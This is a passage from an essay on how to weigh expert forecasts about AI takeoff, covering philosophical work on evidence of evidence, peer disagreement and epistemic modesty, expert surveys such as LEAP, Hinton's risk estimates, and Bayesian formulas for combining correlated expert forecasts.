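How to combine an expert's estimate with one's own evidence depends on why the expert knows better. In 2004 the philosopher Ned Hall distinguished *database experts*, who have more information than the listener, from *analyst experts*, who are better at judging what a given body of information supports. An employee who has seen a company's unreleased results is a database expert. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who made forecasts about the Millennium problems, was closer to an analyst expert, because anyone could have read the prize rules he relied on.

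If a database expert knows everything the listener knows and more, and reasons well, the listener should adopt the expert's credence *x* in the claim *H*:

$$P(H \mid \text{expert's credence in } H \text{ is } x) = x.$$

An analyst may lack some of the listener's own evidence *E*. The listener should then adopt the credence that the analyst would have if she took that evidence into account:

$$P(H \mid E,\ \text{expert's credence in } H \text{ given } E \text{ is } x) = x.$$

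Suppose an engineer gives a fast takeoff a 70% chance, and the next day an earthquake destroys a large share of the world's chip factories. A listener should then want to know what chance he would give now. If he had explained that his forecast depends on a growing supply of chips, she could make a fair guess, but from the number alone she can't tell whether to change it a lot or not at all. The same problem arises whenever she knows something relevant and can't tell whether the expert has already allowed for it.

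Listeners can check whether an expert has better information more easily than whether the expert reasons better. They can ask whether the expert had access to a company's data, and sometimes an outsider such as METR will confirm what the data were like. Evidence that AI researchers are good analysts is harder to find, and in the test of research ideas described earlier, the experts did no better than guessing.

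An analyst's forecast can be useful even to a listener who has seen all the same evidence, because it may help her correct a mistake in her reasoning. But she shouldn't also treat the forecast as a sign of facts she hasn't seen, or she will count their shared evidence twice.

### Whether a forecast shows that good reasons exist

People who trust an unexplained forecast often assume that the expert must have reasons for it. The philosopher Richard Feldman summarized this idea as "evidence of evidence is evidence". If I have evidence that somebody has evidence for a claim, I have some evidence for the claim too.

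*Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence* (Fitelson 2011) showed that evidence that someone has evidence for a claim isn't always evidence for the claim itself. Suppose someone draws a card at random from an ordinary pack, and John sees which card it is. I learn only that it is black. This doubles the chance that John saw the ace of spades, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, and seeing the ace of spades would be conclusive evidence that the card is an ace. So I have gained evidence that John has evidence for an ace. But learning the colour hasn't changed the chance that the card is an ace, which was 4 in 52 and is now 2 in 26.

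The inference fails because "black" affects the chance of an ace in two ways that cancel out. It makes the ace of spades more likely, but it also rules out the two red aces. Similarly, if an AI company doubles its order for chips, its researchers may have seen results showing that larger models will be far more capable, but they are also less likely to have found a way to manage with fewer chips. An outsider who considers only the first possibility will treat the order as stronger evidence of AI progress than it is.

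Fitelson also refuted a version that combines the two pieces of evidence. A man's full head of white hair makes it more likely that John, who knows the man's age, knows he is over 35. Being over 35 is some evidence of baldness, but a man over 35 with a full head of hair is not bald.

Philosophers have kept revising the principle and finding faults in the new versions. According to Moretti (2016), in *Tal and Comesaña on evidence of evidence*, Juan Comesaña and Eyal Tal found that Fitelson's examples don't refute the version Feldman actually endorsed, but only because that version is trivially true. They proposed another version, which Moretti claims to refute. McCutcheon, in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, thinks Moretti's refutation fails but offers a different refutation.

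*Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off* has a more useful result for a listener, which is that the slogan holds if the first piece of evidence bears on the claim only through the second. The card example doesn't meet this condition, because "black" also bears on the other aces. An expert's forecast usually comes close to meeting it. Her saying that a takeoff is near hardly affects whether it is, so her statement is informative mainly because of whatever led her to make it. Company leaders are a partial exception, since they can help make their own forecasts come true.

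Let *F* be the forecast, *G* the possibility that the expert has good reasons for it, and *H* the claim itself. If *F* bears on *H* only through *G*, then

$$P(H \mid F) = P(G \mid F)\,P(H \mid G) + P(\text{not } G \mid F)\,P(H \mid \text{not } G).$$

In a hypothetical group of 100 experts, 20 have seen strong evidence that a takeoff is near, and 18 of them forecast one. Of the other 80, 24 also forecast one, because of their colleagues' mood, a vivid demonstration or a love of attention. The chance that any one of these 42 forecasts comes from an expert who has seen strong evidence is therefore 18 in 42, or 43%. If a takeoff has a 70% chance when the expert has seen such evidence and a 20% chance when she has not, hearing her forecast one should raise a listener's estimate from 30% to 41%.

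An unexplained forecast is therefore evidence that good reasons exist, but it doesn't prove it. In this example they probably don't exist, even though nine out of ten well-informed experts forecast a takeoff. The result depends mostly on how often experts make such forecasts without good reasons, and the swings in opinion since 2024 suggest that this isn't rare. Another expert's good reasons may also outweigh the first expert's, so a listener who infers good reasons from an early forecast should infer them from a late one too.

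### When an argument makes its author irrelevant

If the listener later hears the expert's reasons and can judge them, she should rely less on who gave them. Yudkowsky argues for this using *conditional independence*. Two things are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one doesn't help you predict the other.

His example is a garden sprinkler that runs only at night, and then only about a tenth of the time. If you know only that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and also learning that it is night doesn't change it, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler.

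Yudkowsky thinks truth, arguments and experts form a chain of the same kind. A true claim tends to have good arguments in its favour, and experts believe it because of those arguments. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist. But if *A* is the complete argument and *B* is the fact that an expert believes its conclusion *H*, then for someone who has fully examined *A*,

$$P(H \mid A, B) = P(H \mid A).$$

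If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons, a listener should believe the geologist. If both then give equally good technical arguments, and the listener can follow them and has checked the references, she should trust the geologist at most slightly more.

The equation holds only if the listener has the whole argument and can judge it as well as the expert. Yudkowsky accepts that this never quite happens. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging a single step may take decades of experience.

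An expert's endorsement of an argument matters when he can see something in it that the listener can't. Suppose a listener finds no mistake in an argument for a fast takeoff, but knows that one in four arguments that look this good to her has a serious flaw. She gives a fast takeoff an 80% chance if the argument is sound and a 20% chance if it is flawed, so her credence is 65%. She then learns that an expert endorses the argument. If he would endorse every sound argument and catch four out of five flaws, the chance of a flaw falls from 25% to about 6%, and her credence rises to 76%. If he endorses everything that supports his opinion, her credence should stay at 65%. If she could rule out a flaw herself, her credence would be 80% whatever he thought.

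An author's confidence doesn't make up for gaps in his argument unless he has unpublished replies that fill them. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that very high confidence in a fast takeoff would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s, because the case for it had significant gaps. Yudkowsky and others who expected a fast takeoff had not yet dealt with many of the possible arguments for a slow one. When other people later published such arguments, a number of people became much more sympathetic to slow takeoff. Someone who had simply adopted Yudkowsky's confidence could not have seen these gaps.

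How much to defer to an expert who gives a weak explanation depends on what she says about it. If she says it is the best case anyone could make, her credentials don't make up for its weakness. She still deserves some deference if she says it is only the part she can put into words and there is evidence that she has tacit knowledge of this kind of question. Experts are more likely to have such knowledge about training runs than about AI takeoff.

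### What a demand for reasons can damage

Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that requiring experts to justify themselves to outsiders puts pressure on them to use only the reasons that outsiders will accept. This is a drawback because experts often act on considerations that outsiders can't follow, either because they take training to assess or because they are tacit.

Nguyen describes several degrees to which having to give acceptable reasons can affect an expert. She may decide as before and invent a reason afterwards. She may avoid decisions she can't justify that way. Or she may begin to think in those terms herself, which wastes her training. For example, the rating service Charity Navigator long judged charities largely by how little they spent on overhead. Donors could understand this measure, so charities competed to cut their costs, and some ended up with too few staff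 to do their work well.

The same could happen to a forecaster who has to defend a timeline in public. She may cite METR's time horizon chart because anyone can look it up, although her real reason is a change she has noticed in how models handle unfamiliar problems. After a few years, she may no longer pay attention to the change. Her forecasts would then be easier to check but would contain less that outsiders couldn't work out from the chart themselves.

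The reply is that outsiders who never hear an expert's reasons can't tell whether the expert understands more than they do, is mistaken, or has something to gain. Nguyen accepts this, saying that corruption and the pursuit of subtle goods are "very hard for the non-expert to tell apart", and he thinks there is no painless way to have both trust and openness.

Some fields have what he calls a *litmus test*, a result that anyone can recognise as success. People can trust bridge engineers because their bridges stay up. Engineers rely on materials scientists, who rely on physicists, so an outsider who trusts the engineers can also trust these scientists, even if she will never understand their work. AI researchers have a litmus test for building AI, since anyone can see that their systems work. But this test gives outsiders reason to trust the researchers, and the experts they rely on, about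 building AI, which is a different skill from forecasting its effects.

Nguyen thinks close scrutiny of experts is most justified when the stakes are high and the experts are likely to be biased or corrupt, and most harmful when the experts are skilled and well-meaning but the people checking on them are not. Takeoff forecasts fit the case for scrutiny fairly well. Governments may base drastic decisions on them, many forecasters have money or reputation at stake, and there is little sign that forecasters have a trained intuition about takeoffs that questioning could ruin. The case for leaving experts alone is stronger for narrow judgements they make every week, such as which experiment to stop.

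The people asking for reasons can also be a smaller group than the general public. *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency* distinguishes disclosing information, making it accessible to the public, and setting up ways for people to criticise it, and warns that each can backfire. A forecaster could explain her hunches to a few colleagues who understand training runs and don't work for her employer, and they could publish whether they were convinced. Outsiders would then have to trust those colleagues, as readers of METR's redacted report have to trust METR, but she could give her real reasons without having to make them understandable to everyone.

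## What to do when experts disagree and cannot say why

A listener who hears only one expert's date for highly capable AI can consider adopting it. But experts give dates that are decades apart, so she can't adopt them all.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they agree, the median expert expected it to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

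These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than they would be without that assumption. Someone who gave all the median expert's answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and would not reach 50% until about 2057. The years 2039 and 2065 show a typical expert's uncertainty rather than the disagreement among experts.

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Some of the gap comes from definitions. An AI could replace those researchers inside one company without being for sale, affordable or good at law, and LEAP's panellists might take years to agree that AGI had arrived. The panellists also answered six months before the Project's latest forecast. But definitions can explain a gap of more than 20 years only if AI that outdoes the best AI researchers takes decades to master other office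 work. The Project does not expect that, so most of the gap is real disagreement.

### Where the disagreement lies

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured how much LEAP's experts disagree. If expert *i*'s forecast has a centre *μᵢ* and a variance *σᵢ²*, the total variance across the panel is

$$V = \text{average of } \sigma_i^2 + \text{variance of the } \mu_i.$$

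The experts' own uncertainty, the *σᵢ²* term, made up 49% of the total variance, and disagreement between experts made up the other 51%. If all the experts came to share one central forecast, the standard deviation would therefore shrink only to about 70% (√0.49) of its present size. Even someone who could identify the best expert on the panel would probably face a wide range of possible outcomes.

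The experts also disagreed widely on particular questions. A quarter expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected them to bring in less than 10%.

Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. Two computer scientists may easily disagree more than the average computer scientist and the average economist do. So a listener probably can't resolve the disagreement by asking which profession knows most about the question.

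Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, went further by splitting each forecast in two. They asked how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and then what would happen to the economy in each case. An expert's overall forecast should be

$$f_i = \sum_s p_i(s)\,g_i(s),$$

where *pᵢ(s)* is the probability she gives scenario *s* and *gᵢ(s)* is the growth rate, say, that she expects in it. Two economists who forecast different growth rates may disagree about *p*, about *g*, or about both.

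The respondents disagreed mostly about *g*, the effects of highly capable AI, and less about how soon it will come. Economists' overall forecasts were fairly close together, but spread out when the economists had to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at most mental and physical tasks. Experts can therefore agree on an overall forecast while disagreeing about the case that matters most. Differences within each group of respondents were again larger than those between groups.

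The study was about growth and employment, so it doesn't show that experts on takeoff disagree for the same reason. But a listener can borrow its method. If two experts give her different probabilities of a catastrophe, she can ask both what their probability would be if AI matched human researchers in 2028. If the new answers are close, the experts disagree about when that will happen, and she can look for evidence about timelines. Experts can often answer such a question even if they can't explain their probabilities.

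### Giving a peer equal weight

Philosophers have long asked how experts should respond to each other's opinions. Two people are *epistemic peers* on a question if they are equally well informed about it and equally good at judging it. In 2007 David Christensen described two friends, equally good at mental arithmetic, who each work out in their heads what one share of a restaurant bill comes to. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thought each should become much less sure of their own answer and about equally confident in both.

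Adam Elga defended a general version the same year, now known as the *equal weight view*. On this view, if you thought before a disagreement that you and your peer were equally likely to be right, the disagreement alone gives you no reason to favour your own judgment. He argued that the alternative has an absurd result. Two judges might watch a hundred close horse races and disagree about ten of them. If one judge may give her own judgment slightly more weight each time they disagree, she can conclude after the tenth disagreement that her colleague is usually the one who is wrong, without having seen a photograph of any finish.

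Thomas Kelly objected that this leaves out the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the public evidence about AI supports a 20% chance of a fast takeoff. Nadia and Omar both study it, and she arrives at 20% while he arrives at 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly thinks Nadia should stay closer to 20%, because the public evidence still supports that number. Their disagreement is further evidence, so she should move a little, but Omar should move much more. Kelly also pointed out that if both had misread the evidence and said 80%, their agreement would not make 80% reasonable.

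Kelly seems right that reasoning well should count for something. But Omar also believes he has read the evidence correctly, so he can't tell from Kelly's account that he is the one who should revise his number. A listener who knows only the two numbers can't tell either. She has no reason to favour Nadia until somebody shows her the evidence, so the equal weight view gives her the right answer by default.

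Elga admitted that his view gives less guidance in messy disputes. People who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related questions, and each thinks the other is wrong about those too, so neither regards the other as a peer. Experts who disagree about AI takeoff are often in this position. One who expects a fast takeoff may think a sceptic is also wrong about benchmarks, chips and how much AI has already sped up research. A listener without firm views on those questions does not have this reason to dismiss either expert.

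#### Before and after sharing reasons

When two people disagree before sharing their reasons, each may know something the other doesn't, so learning the other's estimate is a bit like learning a new fact. If they have different evidence pointing the same way, both may even have reason to become more confident than either was at first. Once they have shared everything, neither estimate can reflect evidence the other person hasn't seen. If they still disagree, at least one of them has judged the evidence badly, or the evidence allows more than one reasonable answer.

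When two experts disagree and give no reasons for their forecasts, a listener can't tell whether they have seen different evidence or judged the same evidence differently. Asking each of them what they have seen that the other hasn't would help, even if neither can explain how they got from the evidence to a forecast.

### Van Inwagen's insight

Some experts still disagree after sharing all their reasons. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen believes that we can't have free will if earlier events determine everything we do. David Lewis, whom he admired as a philosopher, believed that we can. Lewis knew and understood all of van Inwagen's arguments. In a 1996 essay, van Inwagen tentatively suggested that he might have some insight that Lewis lacked. If so, he couldn't communicate it, because he had already told Lewis everything he could.

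An expert can, in principle, have an insight that they can't explain. The neonatal nurses could sense infections before they could say how. But the nurses found out within days whether a baby was ill, whereas nobody has ever checked an intuition about free will against the answer. David Lewis could also have suggested that he had such an insight about free will.

The problem is harder with two AI experts. Leila trains large models and gives a 70% chance that takeoff will last less than a year. Marcus plans data centres and gives 10%. They spend a weekend going through every argument, and at the end each says they can just see that the other is wrong.

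Let *g* be the share of such feelings that come from a genuine insight, meaning one that leads to the truth. Leila and Marcus can't both have one, because they have reached opposite conclusions. If their feelings would otherwise be genuine independently of each other, the chance that Leila's is genuine is

$$\frac{g(1-g)}{1-g^2} = \frac{g}{1+g}.$$

If Leila and Marcus are equally qualified and have opposite feelings that neither can explain, the probability that Leila's is a genuine insight is never more than one half. If 80% of such feelings are genuine, she should have been 80% sure of hers before she met Marcus, but only 44% sure afterwards. His feeling also has a 44% chance of being genuine, and there is an 11% chance that neither is. So an expert can't reasonably rely on an insight she can't explain once she meets an equally qualified expert who claims the opposite. She needs something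 that sets her apart from him, such as a record of successful predictions or access to better data.

A listener has even less reason to rely on an expert's intuition than the expert does, since she doesn't have the intuition herself. Van Inwagen could at least say that his view of free will seemed true to him, whereas she only hears two people say that their views seem true to them.

Leila and Marcus may, however, have insight into different parts of the question. Her feeling probably comes from watching training runs, and his from trying to get enough chips and electricity. If a listener asks about each part separately, Leila may say there is an 80% chance that AI will make research ten times faster if there is enough computing power, and Marcus may say there is a 30% chance that there will be enough. If the listener trusts each of them on the part they know best, she gets 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%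 as the chance of a takeoff, an estimate neither expert would have given. This calculation assumes that a takeoff needs nothing else, but it makes better use of the two experts than trying to decide whose feeling about the whole takeoff is genuine.

### The case for modest belief

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has studied catastrophic biological risks, defended a stronger rule than the equal weight view in his 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He thinks people should almost always base their credences on the balance of opinion among their peers and those who know better, and give their own opinion no more weight than any other peer's.

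Lewis argues from the point of view of a bystander. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are equally good at identifying trees and have discussed this one at length. Oliver, the bystander, knows nothing about trees, so his best estimate is the average, 60%. Over thousands of such trees, he would do worse if he always leaned towards Adam or always towards Beatrice. Adam has no better reason than Oliver to think that he is more accurate than Beatrice, so he should also say 60%. If Adam objects that he has seen the shape of the leaves, Lewis replies that Adam already took the leaves into account when he said 80%, and would be counting them twice.

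For everyday use, Lewis suggests finding the people most likely to know the answer, believing them if they agree, and having little confidence in any answer if they don't. Many people reject expert opinion because they have noticed some bias in it, but he thinks they should ask whether they are any better themselves. An economist's politics may distort her views on the minimum wage, but an amateur also has politics and knows less economics.

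Lewis admits that it can be hard to decide who the experts are. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have said that a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any existing one was impossible, while the physicists working on one knew better. Someone with a question about takeoff could likewise follow AI researchers, economists, superforecasters or the staff of AI companies, and she can't choose among them without forming some opinion about takeoff. Anyone who thinks it depends mainly on algorithms will choose different experts from someone who thinks it depends on factories.

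#### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky argued against modest belief in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He accepts that an amateur can't expect to beat the stock market, where traders quickly correct a mispriced share. But many institutions don't correct their mistakes this way. From reading economists he trusted, he had concluded that Japan's central bank was creating too little money. Its governors lost nothing by being wrong, and an outsider who knew better could neither replace them nor easily profit from their error. When the bank changed its policy and the economy improved, he took this as confirmation.

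He thinks people should ask whether the experts in a particular field have both the means and a reason to get the answer right, instead of deferring to experts in general. He also suspects that modesty appeals to people partly because they doubt themselves and fear seeming to claim too high a status, though he says people should judge an idea on its merits before speculating about why others like it.

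His test gives a listener grounds for doubting any consensus on takeoff, since experts rarely face a penalty for bad long-term forecasts. But it shows only that the experts may well be wrong. She still has to answer Lewis's question of why her judgment would be any better, and she faces no penalty either. Lewis adds that even the most reputable contrarians seem to him to do better than chance but still be wrong more often than right. A single success, such as the one about Japan, can't show whether a contrarian is usually right.

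Lewis and Yudkowsky are also arguing about slightly different things. After Lewis posted his essay on the forum LessWrong as Thrasymachus, one reader worried that people would take his strong version to be all that Yudkowsky meant by "modest epistemology". Someone can reject Lewis's rule that her own opinion counts for no more than one peer's and still think she should usually move a long way towards the experts' view.

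The dispute between Lewis and Yudkowsky matters less than it seems to for a listener who knows little about AI. Lewis would tell her to be modest and follow the balance of expert opinion, but experts' answers on takeoff vary so widely that she shouldn't be confident in any of them. Yudkowsky would tell her to work through the arguments herself. If she tries and can't tell which arguments are good, she will end up about as uncertain as a modest person. The dispute matters much more for Leila and Marcus, because under Lewis's rule both would have to give up most of their confidence.

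### Garfinkel on deferring to Yudkowsky

In June 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel applied these questions to Yudkowsky himself in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Many people concerned about AI gave Yudkowsky's estimates extra weight because he had thought about the danger for longer than almost anyone and had invented many of the arguments. But Yudkowsky had also made a series of dramatic predictions that Garfinkel considered wrong or overconfident. When he was young, for example, he expected nanotechnology, the engineering of molecule-sized machines, to kill everyone before long. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers.

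He later conceded that he had not properly supported this conclusion, because he had barely discussed how to weigh the failed predictions against Yudkowsky's experience. He had also used the first examples that came to mind, and though he called them cherry-picked, he did not explain how he found them. This is a serious weakness because four bad predictions would be damning out of five but might be an excellent record out of 50.

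Garfinkel still thinks that inventing an idea is weak evidence of being able to judge it. The first person to take a theory seriously may be attached to it, and may have been first because they became confident before the evidence justified it. People who dismissed the theory and later accepted it have at least shown that they can change their minds. He also thinks that a thinker's influence is irrelevant to how much we should trust their estimates. If Yudkowsky had never published a word and a freak magnetic storm had put his ideas into people's heads instead, his estimates would deserve just as much trust as they do now.

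A critic replied that anyone who says new things will have a mixed record, and that researchers with spotless records mostly have them because they never made a bold claim. The critic agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had been exceptionally good at finding such ideas. Garfinkel answered that people already took the danger seriously by 2022 and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%.

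Both can be right, because they want different things from an expert. A foundation looking for neglected research topics should listen to people who have been early and right about something important, even if they have also been wrong several times. A listener who wants a probability should care more about whether events that an expert calls 90% likely happen nine times out of ten. If only half the events a bold thinker calls 90% likely happen, she can still use his forecasts by reading "90%" as "50%". But to make that correction, she needs a reasonably complete list of his predictions, which Garfinkel's examples don't provide.

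The critic also noticed that judging people by their track records is unfair to those who report their own impressions. A person who always moves towards the average opinion before speaking will seldom look foolish. But if listeners reward this, they will end up deferring to people who are deferring to others.

### Hinton's two numbers

When an expert adjusts his estimate to account for other people's opinions, he can hide how far his own view is from theirs. At a question-and-answer session in June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton said that he actually put the existential risk from AI at more than 50%, but didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. After taking into account the opinions of everyone he knew, he arrived at 10% to 20%.

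So Hinton's independent impression was above 50%, and his all-things-considered view was 10% to 20%. Lewis would approve of the adjustment. But If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page that accompanies a book co-written by Yudkowsky, quotes only the "more than 50 percent". It correctly calls this a personal estimate but leaves out the adjustment. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, gives only the 10% to 20%. A reader who sees only one number will misjudge either Hinton's own reading of the evidence or his overall view.

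When several experts publish only their adjusted numbers, they also hide their disagreement. If one expert's impression is 50% and another's is 4%, and each moves to the average, both will announce 27%. A survey would then show them in perfect agreement, even though they see the evidence very differently.

A comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes a simulation of this. People guess a cow's weight one after another, and each announces

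$$\text{guess} = D \times \text{average guess so far} + (1 - D) \times \text{own observation},$$

where *D* is how much they defer. The commenter found that the more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd's average approached the true weight. The loss can be large. If the first of 100 people reports simply what she sees, the formula implies that with *D* at 50%, the final average is only as accurate as about 42 independent guesses. With *D* at 90%, it is only as accurate as two or three. Early observations get copied into almost every later guess, while later observations hardly count.

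Deferring still makes sense for each person who wants to know the cow's weight. The crowd loses accuracy only because people announce guesses they have already adjusted towards other people's, and don't share their own observations. If they announced both, each person could defer as much as they liked and anyone could average the observations. Although Lewis argues for modesty, he also recommends keeping the two separate, and thinks the number that reflects a person's own judgement is usually more helpful to publish.

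It would also help if experts said whose opinions had influenced their own. Hinton mentioned only the people he knew, who may not be typical of those who have studied the question.

More recent interviews with Hinton show that a listener who hears only one number misses important context. 凤凰网科技's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report on his September BBC interview, says he called 10% a not unreasonable estimate but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible one. He also said that he had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less. In October, according to Constantin, Hinton explained that he was pointing to a serious risk rather than predicting anything specific, since nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

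Hinton's public number has barely changed since 2024, although he thinks the danger is much closer. His own estimate may have stayed above 50%, fallen, or risen to 80% while he kept the public number down to account for other people's opinions. A listener can't tell from the 10% whether two more years of AI progress have made Hinton more worried.

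## How to calculate the weight an expert's forecast deserves

An expert's forecast of a fast takeoff is strong evidence only if she would be much less likely to make it when no fast takeoff was coming. Similarly, a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is poor evidence of a fire, even if it has never missed one. A listener who can roughly estimate how likely the expert is to make her forecast if a fast takeoff is coming, and how likely if it isn't, can calculate how much to change their own probability.

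### From a forecast to a credence

Suppose a listener gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4, and an expert then says that she expects one. If the expert is discerning, she says this 80% of the time when a fast takeoff is coming and 20% of the time when it isn't. The listener multiplies his odds by the ratio of the two rates, then turns the result back into a probability:

$$\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2}=1, \qquad \frac{1}{1+1}=50\%.$$

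An undiscerning expert says it 60% of the time when it is true and 50% of the time when it is false. Her forecast should hardly move him:

$$\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{0.6}{0.5}=0.3, \qquad \frac{0.3}{1+0.3}\approx 23\%.$$

Usually he won't know which sort of expert he is listening to. If he thinks there is a one-in-four chance that she is discerning, he averages the rates before doing anything else. The chance that she forecasts a fast takeoff when one is coming is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.65, and the chance that she forecasts one when none is coming is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.425. So

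$$\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{0.65}{0.425}\approx 0.38, \qquad \frac{0.38}{1+0.38}\approx 28\%.$$

Averaging the two earlier answers, 50% and 23%, with a 25% weight on the first would have given him 30%. That is slightly too high because undiscerning experts forecast fast takeoffs more often than discerning ones, so this forecast lowers the chance that the expert is discerning from 25% to 17%.

If she had said she did not expect a fast takeoff, he should have moved down to 13%. That possibility matters because listeners don't hear experts at random. If a podcast invites only people who expect a fast takeoff, he would have heard the same forecast whether or not it was true, so he should stay at 20%.

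The rates in this example are invented, and nobody has measured them for takeoff. But a listener can also run the calculation backwards to check what he has already assumed. Someone who goes from 5% to 15% after hearing Christiano's number is assuming that Christiano is about 3.4 times as likely to give that number if a takeover is coming as he is if one isn't. Going from 5% to 50% assumes a ratio of 19.

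A comment on the 2022 post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends that a listener with no evidence of his own multiply his odds by the expert's odds. If he thinks a fast takeoff is 20% likely and she says 70%, he moves to 37%. But if she says 40%, he moves down to 14%, although her number is higher than his. That makes sense only if she started at 50% and her evidence then lowered her estimate. If she started at 20%, as he did, her evidence multiplied her odds by 2.7, and he should move up to 40%. So it helps to ask an expert what probability she would have given before she saw her evidence.

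### Combining two dates

When the expert gives a date, the listener can take a weighted average of her date and his own. The weight on hers should be

$$w=\frac{\sigma_L^2}{\sigma_L^2+\sigma_E^2},$$

where *σ_L²* is the variance of the listener's errors and *σ_E²* the variance of the expert's. Suppose he expects superintelligence in 2045 and she expects it in 2031. If dates like his are typically wrong by 12 years and dates like hers by nine, then *w* is 144/(144 + 81) = 0.64, and he should move to 2036. The typical error of the combined date is 7.2 years, smaller than either error alone.

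The expert's variance has to come from her track record. If she says she is sure to within two years and he puts that into the formula, *w* rises to 0.97 and his estimate becomes 2031, so she gets nearly all the weight by sounding certain. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 49 studies in which 530 experts gave ranges for quantities in their own fields. About three quarters of the experts failed a test that someone with accurate ranges would fail only 5% of the time.

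Nobody has a track record on takeoff, but the experts' disagreement puts a lower limit on their errors. If two experts are equally reliable and their errors correlate at *r*, the typical gap *d* between their dates satisfies

$$d^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-r).$$

If such experts typically differ by 14 years, their typical error must be about ten years when *r* is 0, and 14 years when *r* is 0.5. An expert who says her forecast is accurate to within two years may be right, but the group as a whole is not that accurate.

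The formula for *w* assumes that neither person is biased. If the expert's dates have usually been five years too late, the listener should subtract five years before averaging. It also assumes that their errors are independent. If the errors correlate at *r*, Bates and Granger's 1969 formula for the best weights gives

$$w=\frac{\sigma_L^2-r\sigma_L\sigma_E}{\sigma_L^2+\sigma_E^2-2r\sigma_L\sigma_E}.$$

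When *r* is 0.5, the weight on the expert's date rises from 0.64 to 0.77, and the combined date has a typical error of 8.6 years, barely less than the nine years for her date alone. When *r* is 0.75, her weight reaches 1 and his date adds nothing. A listener who formed his view by reading the same reports as the expert, but less carefully, should adopt her date.

Averaging experts' forecasts can also produce a date that none of them believes in. If one expert is sure an event will happen between 2027 and 2029, and another is sure it will happen between 2047 and 2049, averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2037 to 2039, which both rule out. Cooke and colleagues call averaging ranges this way a common and severe mistake. They recommend averaging the probabilities instead, which here puts half the probability on each range. In one of their studies, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground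 beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200, and the average of the experts' median estimates was 533. When the researchers averaged the experts' probabilities instead, the median of the combined distribution was close to 200.

### Ten experts who count as two

Experts' forecasts are rarely independent, so multiplying the odds once for each expert who makes the same forecast usually overstates the evidence. With ten discerning experts, this calculation would raise a listener's probability from 20% to more than 99.999%.

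If *n* equally reliable experts have errors that correlate at *r*, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right].$$

Independent experts would reach the same variance with a smaller number of people,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived this result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and described the upper limits as "remarkably low".

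| Correlation (*r*) | 2 experts count as | 10 experts count as | 100 experts count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

A correlation of 0.5 means that half the variance in each expert's error comes from something they all share, such as a misleading benchmark. Averaging more experts cancels their individual errors but not the shared one, so a group of any size counts as at most two independent experts. The formula applies to estimates of a quantity and is only a rough guide for yes-or-no forecasts. As a rough guide, it implies that ten discerning experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 should move the listener from 20% to about 76%, and ten undiscerning ones to about 26%.

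Correlations this high are normal in fields where researchers have measured them. In half a century of forecasts by professional economists in the US, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025, *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*) found that forecasters' errors correlated at about 0.8 for economic growth and 0.6 for inflation. Averaging five growth forecasts for the next quarter cut the mean squared error by 16%, and averaging 15 cut it by only 18 or 19%. Cooke (2025, *Wisdom or Madness*) used a different measure on 40 panels of specialists and found a lower average correlation, 0.39. He also found that agreement within a panel did not show whether the panel was right, because experts who agreed with their colleagues tended to be accurate on good panels and inaccurate on bad ones.

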